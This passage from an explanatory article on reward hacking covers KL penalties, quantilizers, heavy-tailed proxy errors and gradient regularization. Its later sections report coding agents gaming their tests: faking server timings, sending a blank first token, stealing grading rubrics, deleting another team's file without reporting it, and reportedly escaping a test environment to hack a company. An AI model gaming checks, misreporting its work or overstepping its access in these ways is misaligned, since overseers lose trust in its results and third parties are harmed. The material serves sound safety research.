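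Wachi and colleagues also tested a gentler rule, which limits how far the final choice can depart from a random choice among the answers that pass the filter. It kept the unsafe share closer to the starting level with Beaver. But with Skywork it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n, because it relied less on a reward model that happened to favour safe answers.

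A developer looking only at the proxies could not have told the two cases apart. With either reward model, every returned answer had passed Llama Guard, and picking the top scorer from a larger pool can only raise the reward model's score. The researchers saw the difference only because they had a separate classifier, from HarmBench, that played no part in choosing the answers. That classifier also makes mistakes, and Wachi and colleagues do not treat it as the truth, but the answers had not been selected for fooling it.

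## Training a language model with a penalty for leaving its starting behaviour

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and has to generate n answers to every prompt. Developers can instead train the model with reinforcement learning so that its first answer is more likely to score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model gives the score. Developers usually subtract from this score a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the starting model, which serves as the base policy.

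### The objective and its best policy

Let γ(y) be the probability that the base policy gives answer y, and U(y) the answer's proxy score. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[U] − β KL(π‖γ)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, and the KL divergence averages log(π(y)/γ(y)) over π's answers, as it did for best-of-n.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. The average score changes in proportion to the difference between the two answers' scores. The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between their log ratios. At the optimum no such move helps, so U(y) − β log(π(y)/γ(y)) must be the same for every answer. This gives

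π(y) = γ(y) e^(U(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which gives the full derivation, describes this as "exponentially tilting" the base policy by the reward. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy, according to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). Training therefore amounts to moving the model towards the tilted policy.

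Like a quantilizer, the tilted policy starts from a base distribution, shifts probability towards high-scoring options, and never chooses an option that the base distribution rules out. It imitates the base policy when β is very large and becomes a maximizer as β approaches zero.

### An average instead of a cap

The KL penalty has no equivalent of the quantilizer's 1/q limit on single actions, because it restricts only an average of logarithms.

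Suppose the base policy takes some action once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. If the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats, nearly 400 times as much, but it can't take that action more than once in 100,000 attempts. A policy limited only by a maximum KL divergence of 2.3 nats could take the action about 20% of the time.

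In the stock-trading example, the tilted policy with β at $200,000 crashes the market 1.1% of the time, about as often as a 1% quantilizer. But its harmless plans earn only about $54,000 on average, compared with $99,500 for the quantilizer's. Halving β to $100,000 raises the chance of a crash to 56%. The quantilizer uses profits only to rank the plans, while the tilted policy favours the crash plan more strongly the more that plan earns.

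A proxy with a limited range restores a kind of cap. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the tilted policy can make an answer at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the base policy does, or about 148 times when β is 0.2. The penalty is least reliable when the proxy occasionally gives an enormous score by mistake.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when such mistakes make the penalty ineffective. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Extreme values are then rare, but an optimizer can make them more likely without incurring a large penalty.

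Suppose that under the base policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Training could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, which adds at least 10 points or so to the average score and requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the base policy. Raising the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but requires less than 0.0002 nats. The same gain therefore requires less divergence as the errors get larger. If the tail were light, with a chance of e^(−t), raising the chances to the same levels would require about 10 nats in each case.

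Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Those policies barely differ from the base policy, so if the true value has a light tail, their average true value is no better than the base policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in the theorem training achieves nothing rather than doing harm. Training could do harm if rare, extremely damaging answers gave the true value a heavy negative tail, because a tiny KL divergence would then also allow a large loss.

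A quantilizer only partly avoids this problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among all options above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base level, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. A quantilizer with a tiny q would therefore lose what it had gained, though its 1/q limit on hidden costs would still hold.

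The result reverses when the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but the one for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward while moving more than 13 nats from its starting behaviour. The search covered a tiny fraction of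 the possible sequences, so a stronger search might still find extreme errors.

Light-tailed errors alone don't make a proxy safe, because the errors may depend on the quality of the answer. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution, and the proxy makes large errors only for answers within one standard deviation of the average. However strong the selection, the highest-scoring answers are then almost all mediocre ones whose errors raised their scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works as well as it does.

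Their theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist, and training might never reach them. They expect the score and the KL divergence to grow together in many cases. Developers can rule out this particular failure with a bounded reward, but a bound can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A base policy that only predicts

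So far we have assumed a base policy that people trust. In practice, the base policy is a model that has learned to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference matters a great deal.

An agent that stays close to a good imitator of a trusted person, as measured by KL divergence, may not stay close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and a model that predicts the person well gives that action a small probability. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

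A careful predictor must leave some probability on things the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues consider an idealized Bayesian imitator, which weighs every prediction rule a computer program can express. Each extra bit in a rule's program halves the rule's initial weight, and rules that predict the person badly lose weight. For any rule that has predicted well so far, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, such as the first time an action would send an email to the White House, and from then on predicts whatever action earns the most reward.

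If the addition takes 100 bits of code, the second rule starts with 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the first rule's weight. That ratio stays the same however much human behaviour the imitator observes, because the two rules have always made the same predictions so far. The imitator therefore always assigns a small probability to a sudden switch to maximizing reward.

An optimizer can use this by waiting for the event and then switching, which adds at most 100 bits of KL divergence (about 69 nats) in total, however long it goes on maximizing. Spread over a million later actions, that is a ten-thousandth of a bit per action. With more training data, the switch adds more divergence because the simplest events stop being unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

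The conclusion holds only if the highest rewards come from dangerous behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the agent is clever enough to find that behaviour. The argument also assumes an imitator that no computer could run. Cohen and colleagues answer that if extremely careful and open-minded reasoning has this flaw, increasingly careful learning systems might develop it too.

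### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. A small classifier rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended at 256 tokens. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, so they gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the base policy for the whole episode.

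With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent could collect this score many times in one episode. It used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy with moderate success.

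A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make something that happens in one of every 22,000 conversations happen in all of them. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 had a teacher who kept silent when a student said things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they were right, the agent had moved further from actual human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour.

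When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89%. Longer episodes with the same total KL budget did not make silence less frequent, and made it more frequent for the 20-nat agent, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor the KL divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change of behaviour.

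The experiment is small, and Cohen and colleagues left out one of the four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn enough reward. The experiment also did not test the claim that maximizing reward is simple in itself. Silence was easy to reach because it is a simple pattern that a text predictor readily continues. But the result supports the central mechanism, in which a predictor gives too much probability to simple behaviour and an optimizer finds that behaviour.

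### Refusing what a person might never do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of prediction rules that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three rules give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder.

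If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the person. Requests for help become rarer over time, since the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite number, but the expected number of requests can still be infinite. This would happen, for example, if the probability of a request at step t were 1/√t, because the cubes would have a finite sum but the probabilities themselves would not.

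Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible rules, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out the rule that matters.

Their objection to learned imitators also applies to quantilizers, because the 1/q limit is then measured against the imitator's probabilities rather than the person's. If an imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to something the person would never do, a 1% quantilizer might do it as often as once in 10,000 attempts. The quantilizer is still much better than an agent with a KL budget of 14 nats, which could do it every time.

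As with the daily trading plans, the advantage depends on quantilizing once, over whole policies. Quantilizing each step separately could make a one-in-a-million opening certain in just three steps. A quantilizer that used the pessimistic imitator as its base distribution would regain its original guarantee, because 1/q times the imitator's probability is never more than 1/q times the person's.

### Penalizing visited states

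A penalty can also fail because it measures the wrong kind of distance. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues this from its definition of reward hacking, in which the correlation between proxy and true reward holds under a base policy but breaks down under optimization.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But an agent that maximizes average speed has its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

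They prove a lower limit on how much true reward a policy gains. Let ρ be the correlation under the base policy. Let G_U and G_V be the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations. Then

G_V ≥ (1/ρ) × (G_U − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. To calculate it, we divide how often the new policy visits each combination of situation and action by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. If ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation, but if χ² is 4, it doesn't guarantee any true gain.

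Because χ² averages the ratio rather than its logarithm, it rises much more when a policy makes a rare action more likely. The action that went from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 0.006 nats to the KL divergence but about 1 to χ². A policy with the same χ² as a 10% quantilizer, which is 9, could take that action only about 0.3% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer. χ² limits rare actions more tightly than the KL penalty but less tightly than the quantilizer's cap.

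Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to the states a policy visits, whereas RLHF compares only the probabilities of actions. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy. But the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states captures this change. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but not for an agent that acts over many steps.

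They compared the penalties in five settings. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
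| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. The KL penalty prevented this, but in pandemic and glucose control the agents did little or no better than the base policy. In glucose control, the penalty on visited states achieved most of the improvement possible with the true reward. A χ² penalty on actions alone did not help there, so the benefit came from applying the penalty to states. For the chatbot, only the change from KL to χ² could matter, and it made little difference.

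These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because each comes from the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A designer who could measure true reward well enough to choose this weight would have little need for a proxy. The theory recommends a weight, but it depends on ρ, which the designer would have to estimate by checking a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

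### Training without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that it isn't necessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. According to *MiMo* (2025), removing the penalty released the model's full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the omission common practice and reports no over-optimization as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the model and a copy of its starting version.

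Other results suggest that the penalty still has uses. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without it, but then began to forget earlier knowledge and consistently did worse on general benchmarks. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared ways of estimating the KL divergence during training. An unbiased estimate gave the best results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, although a larger β made performance worse. When models learned from answers produced by slightly older versions of themselves, training was stable with a suitable estimate and less stable with no penalty.

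Some of these benefits have little to do with staying near a trusted policy. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard training method collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were sparse. But that penalty measured the distance from the version of the model that had just generated the training data, so it kept each step small without limiting the total change from the model's starting behaviour.

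A model trained with nothing to keep it close to its base policy lacks the feature that made RLHF resemble a quantilizer, so its developers rely on the proxy being right wherever training leads. This is more reasonable when the proxy is a rule that checks a mathematical answer than when it is a reward model or an AI judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the proxy is a reward model or an AI judge.

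### Pessimistic scores and flat maxima

One substitute is to make the proxy itself more cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly adjust it to reduce how far the answers best-of-64 would pick with it outscore typical answers, while still predicting people's comparisons well. As a result, an answer keeps a high score only if the human data support it.

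They tested this on a model with about a billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. They used a larger language model to judge how often its summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

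The pessimistic reward model hardly improved on the best result with the ordinary one. But it reached its result without a penalty and at a KL divergence of 114, which shows that a model can move a long way from its base policy without getting worse. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, Xu and colleagues knew the true reward, and their method scored 98.3 against 91.8 for the usual penalty. Their theoretical guarantee only compares the result with policies that the human data cover, so it gives little assurance about behaviour nobody has rated.

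Ackermann and colleagues change where training tends to settle, without changing the reward model. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change to the language model makes the score drop. Their method, gradient regularization, steers training towards flatter regions by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the training objective. The gradient's length measures how steeply the average score changes as the language model's parameters change. To estimate the extra term with little computation, the program changes the parameters slightly and computes the gradient again.

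They compared it with the KL penalty on following instructions, where an AI model judged the answers against reference answers, and on solving GSM8K mathematics problems. In one version of the mathematics task, a rule checked the answers during training. In the other, a small language model checked them with access to the correct answers. The table shows the win rate for instructions and the true accuracy for mathematics.

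| Method | Instructions (3 billion parameters) | GSM8K, rule (1.5 billion) | GSM8K, AI judge (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference when a rule scored the answers, which fits the decision to drop it in training recipes of that kind. Training against the AI judge without regularization failed badly. In a run with a smaller model, the answers filled up with brackets and invented formatting tags that won high scores from the judge while true accuracy fell. The length of the gradient rose as this began, so a rise might also serve as a warning sign.

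Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty that periodically takes the current model as its new starting point. On Reddit summaries, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% for a fixed starting point. Moving the starting point lets the model drift away from the original base policy over time, but they attribute the improvement to flatter maxima, because weakening the ordinary penalty did not help as much.

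In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of these and similar methods, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that limits on drift must be combined with changes to the reward, since weaker optimization does not repair an unreliable reward. Gradient regularization has a similar limitation. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, in which case their method would favour the error and the length of the gradient would not reveal it.

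## Coding agents that exploit their tests, and what developers do about it

Carey's games and most of the other test beds so far contained exploits that researchers had planted or already knew about. Coding agents now work on tasks where nobody has listed the options, so unforeseen maxima could appear without researchers planting them. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), for example, gives an agent a language model, one graphics processor and two hours to build a server that runs the model as fast as possible. The score is the speed-up over a slow standard server, with no upper limit.

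The benchmark's designers expected some agents to gain speed by ruining the model. A server therefore passes only if it answers at least 95% as many multiple-choice questions correctly as the slow server, which got 128 of 500 right, so it needs at least 122 correct answers. The instructions also forbid tampering with the evaluation, and an AI judge inspects every run for cheating.

### Six million times faster

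On a task that required long answers, an agent running GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that reported 118 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. The reported time per token was 6.4 nanoseconds, about six million times faster than the slow server's 41 milliseconds. No graphics processor can run a model of that size that fast. The best agent averaged a speed-up of 12 on the same task. The agent running GPT-5.3 Codex had subverted the measurement, but its server still answered 122 questions correctly, the minimum needed to pass.

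In Arbital's schema, the proxy U is measured speed, and the true objective V is fast text from the real model. The policy the designers had in mind, π₁, is to tune the server, and π₀ is to corrupt the timing. The schema fits imperfectly because the designers had foreseen tampering in general and banned it. But they could not list every form it might take, and a general ban works only if the agent obeys it or someone notices a violation.

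The case also looks like edge instantiation. Measured speed went far beyond what is physically possible, and accuracy fell to the pass mark, much as a good that the score leaves out falls to its minimum in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because any server that lost a little accuracy for innocent reasons and still passed would have scored between 122 and 127.

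Two runs with different models independently produced a subtler exploit. The task was to shorten the wait for the first token after a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. In both runs, the server sent a single blank space as soon as a request arrived, and only then began to process the prompt. The measured wait fell from 840 milliseconds for the slow server to under 3 milliseconds. The server still generated a normal answer afterwards, so the accuracy test detected no problem. This was an unforeseen maximum, but it had no extreme effect in the outside world, since a user would get a normal answer after a normal wait, with a blank in front of it.

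The judge flagged 11 of 180 runs for cheating. The researchers checked 50 runs by hand and found no false alarms and one violation that the judge had missed.

### How often models exploit a flawed task

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looks for exploits across a wider range of tasks. Each of its eight settings lets a model score well by doing something its users would not want. In two of them, the model must write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. In a third, it must summarize articles from files, one of which is empty.

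The other five settings involve no coding. A sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. A customer-service agent can send its rating link to friendly customers but not to rude ones. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. Two sets of multiple-choice questions give a high score for a wrong or misaligned answer.

Every leading model tested exploited the flaw at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. All of these models are now well behind the frontier.

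Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models to find out whether training was responsible. In each pair, developers had made the second model by using reinforcement learning to train the first to reason. After this training, the exploit rate was higher in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of the starting rate. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because before the extra training some models had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

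Thinking longer had a smaller effect. All six models in that comparison exploited their tests more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models exploited their tests at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

### Permission to stop

Like a mild optimizer, an agent that declines an impossible task accepts a modest result instead of forcing a perfect score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether permission to decline helps in the three settings that have no honest solution. In the data-entry setting, they added a sentence telling the model to leave out any task that turned out to be impossible. In the two programming settings, they told the model it could end the session without submitting code and give a reason.

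Across the three settings combined, this greatly reduced exploits by models from OpenAI and xAI. For the other developers' models, it made no difference or led to slightly more exploits. It worked best in data entry, where exploit rates fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well in programming.

The wording may explain some of the difference. The data-entry sentence is an instruction that the model "should not" add an entry for an impossible task, while the programming prompt only offers a way out. The programming prompt also showed the model the tests' expected output after each failed attempt, which made it easy to write a special case for the faulty test.

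In the data-entry task, the models could read the checking script, which gives a score of zero unless the results file has an entry for all three articles. An agent that maximized this score would have ignored the new sentence in the instructions and kept inventing the missing summary. Nearly all the models gave up the score when the instructions told them to, so they were not maximizing it. Some may have invented the summary under the original prompt because they took its request for an answer for every file literally.

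Permission to stop therefore differs from mild optimization. It changes the task, while a quantilizer limits how hard an agent pursues whatever goal it has. Permission to stop would not restrain an agent that cared only about the score.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried forbidding the specific exploit in each setting. This lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but had less effect in programming. The researchers expect such bans to do less in real use, where nobody knows all the exploits in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits that a program can detect and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, so researchers can test whether a warning prevents an exploit it does not describe.

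### What a cheating rate measures

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the tracker's rates for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

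The cheating described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario therefore gets the same rate as one that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. With the second agent, a user whose work resembled that one scenario would encounter cheating far more often than 0.8% of the time.

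Measured rates can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

A rate also counts a trivial violation the same as a disastrous one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. A violation far worse than deleting a file occurred in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA.

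### Search or habit

The original argument was about an agent that searches a very wide range of options and takes the highest-scoring one. A coding agent may instead use an exploit because its training rewarded similar shortcuts. The US standards agency NIST describes reward hacking as a model converging during training on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. On this account, the search took place during training, and the agent repeats what it found.

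The agents in *INFERENCEBENCH* fit this account fairly well. The median run explored few of the options, trying only one set of custom settings in two hours. Two runs still arrived at the same fake first token, so the trick probably comes readily to such models.

Agents can also pick up exploits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Catching an exploit may therefore not be enough for developers if other agents can still see it.

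Other cases look more like search. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes tests by the evaluation group METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It used various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. In another evaluation, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. A habit could explain why the model looked for answers, but it still had to work out how to get them.

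In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) produced exploits by changing a model's instructions, not its weights. A second model repeatedly rewrote the instructions and kept versions that scored better on a flawed reward. In one setting, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI and correcting sceptical users. The resulting instructions often described the exploit in plain words. Deleting those lines, which is easier than removing a habit from a model's weights, reduced the cheating and raised the true reward. In most of their experiments, Biddulph and Carroll had asked the second model to look for exploits, so these results don't show how often it would have found them unprompted.

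If exploits are mostly habits, limiting how widely an agent searches will not remove them, but better training might. Quantilizing would not help much, because the trained model would be an unsafe base policy. Under the 1/q limit, a 1% quantilizer can cheat up to 100 times as often as its base model, so a model that cheats 0.8% of the time could cheat in up to 80% of runs, and the limit gives no protection with one that cheats 33% of the time. A KL penalty that kept a new model close to the trained model would also tend to preserve the habit. If exploits come from search, however, cleaner training will not be enough, because a more capable agent can find exploits that never came up in training.

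So far, training seems to affect exploit rates more than the length of reasoning does. Reinforcement learning raised the rates by about a third or more in every pair of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, while longer reasoning had a weak and uneven effect. But they could not tell whether the training had reinforced particular exploits or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. A general style that finds exploits in new situations would be much closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

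### Whether optimizing less is worth the cost

Satisficers and quantilizers limit optimization, on the idea that an exploit takes more optimization to find than the behaviour the designers want. Google DeepMind's safety plan predicts that these designs would reduce performance too much, because they restrict legitimate planning as well as exploits. Nobody had tested them on frontier systems when the plan was written.

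The coding cases suggest a different objection to mild optimization. When an exploit is easier than the real task, an agent that tries less hard may be more likely to choose it. For example, inventing a summary is easier than reporting a problem and getting the missing article, and sending a blank space takes much less work than making a server faster.

In its plan, DeepMind is more hopeful about "myopic" training, which limits how far ahead an action's consequences can affect its reward. Suppose an agent writes some tests, then writes code that has to pass them. If training rewards the test-writing whenever the code later passes, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to exploit. Myopic training prevents this by ignoring what happens after the tests are written when it rewards the test-writing.

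Myopic training also reduces performance, because a simple version might produce agents that cannot plan ahead. The proposal therefore adds an overseer who rewards steps that look sensible. A human developer can often recognize that a test covers an important case, even without having thought of that case first. In experiments with language-model agents, combining myopic training with this oversight prevented exploits that take several steps, including the one with easy tests.

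The fake first token would be a harder case for myopic training, because a single edit to the server can produce it. The result would depend largely on whether the overseer read the code. In one of the two runs, the agent had named the trick in a code comment.

How much performance developers can reasonably give up for a safeguard depends on the task and on how much damage a failure would do. Suppose an ordinary agent does $100 worth of work per task and a restrained one does $80 worth, but restraint lowers the chance of a serious exploit from 1% to 0.1%. Restraint is then worthwhile if a serious exploit does more than about $2,200 of damage. Many coding failures do less damage than that. For example, developers can restore a deleted file from a backup. Breaking into another company's systems could do far more damage.

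Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives rough evidence of how much harm misbehaving agents cause. The site has published 3,607 user reports, which an AI classifier sorted by harm. About 79% involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides exploits, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. Still, they suggest that a safeguard too expensive for most coding work could be worth using in a small share of cases.

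On some tasks, restraint may reduce performance very little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first among the agents in *INFERENCEBENCH*, partly because it often checked its working server near the deadline and avoided risky last-minute changes. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 eight hours instead of two, their average scores fell slightly, in part because more runs failed or involved cheating. These results show that more optimization does not always improve performance, even when the agent has a clear score to improve. They do not measure how much quantilizing would reduce performance, because none of these agents was a quantilizer.

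Developers can also restrict an agent's options. A simple automatic search, which tried combinations of documented server settings for two hours, reached an average speed-up of 11.5, compared with 8.1 for the best agent. The search was designed to maximize speed, but none of the listed settings allowed it to fake a first token. However, the restriction also limited how much speed the search could gain. When the researchers counted the best valid server from each run instead of the agent's final submission, the top agent reached a speed-up of 7.8 on the first-token task, while the best automatic search reached only 5.1.
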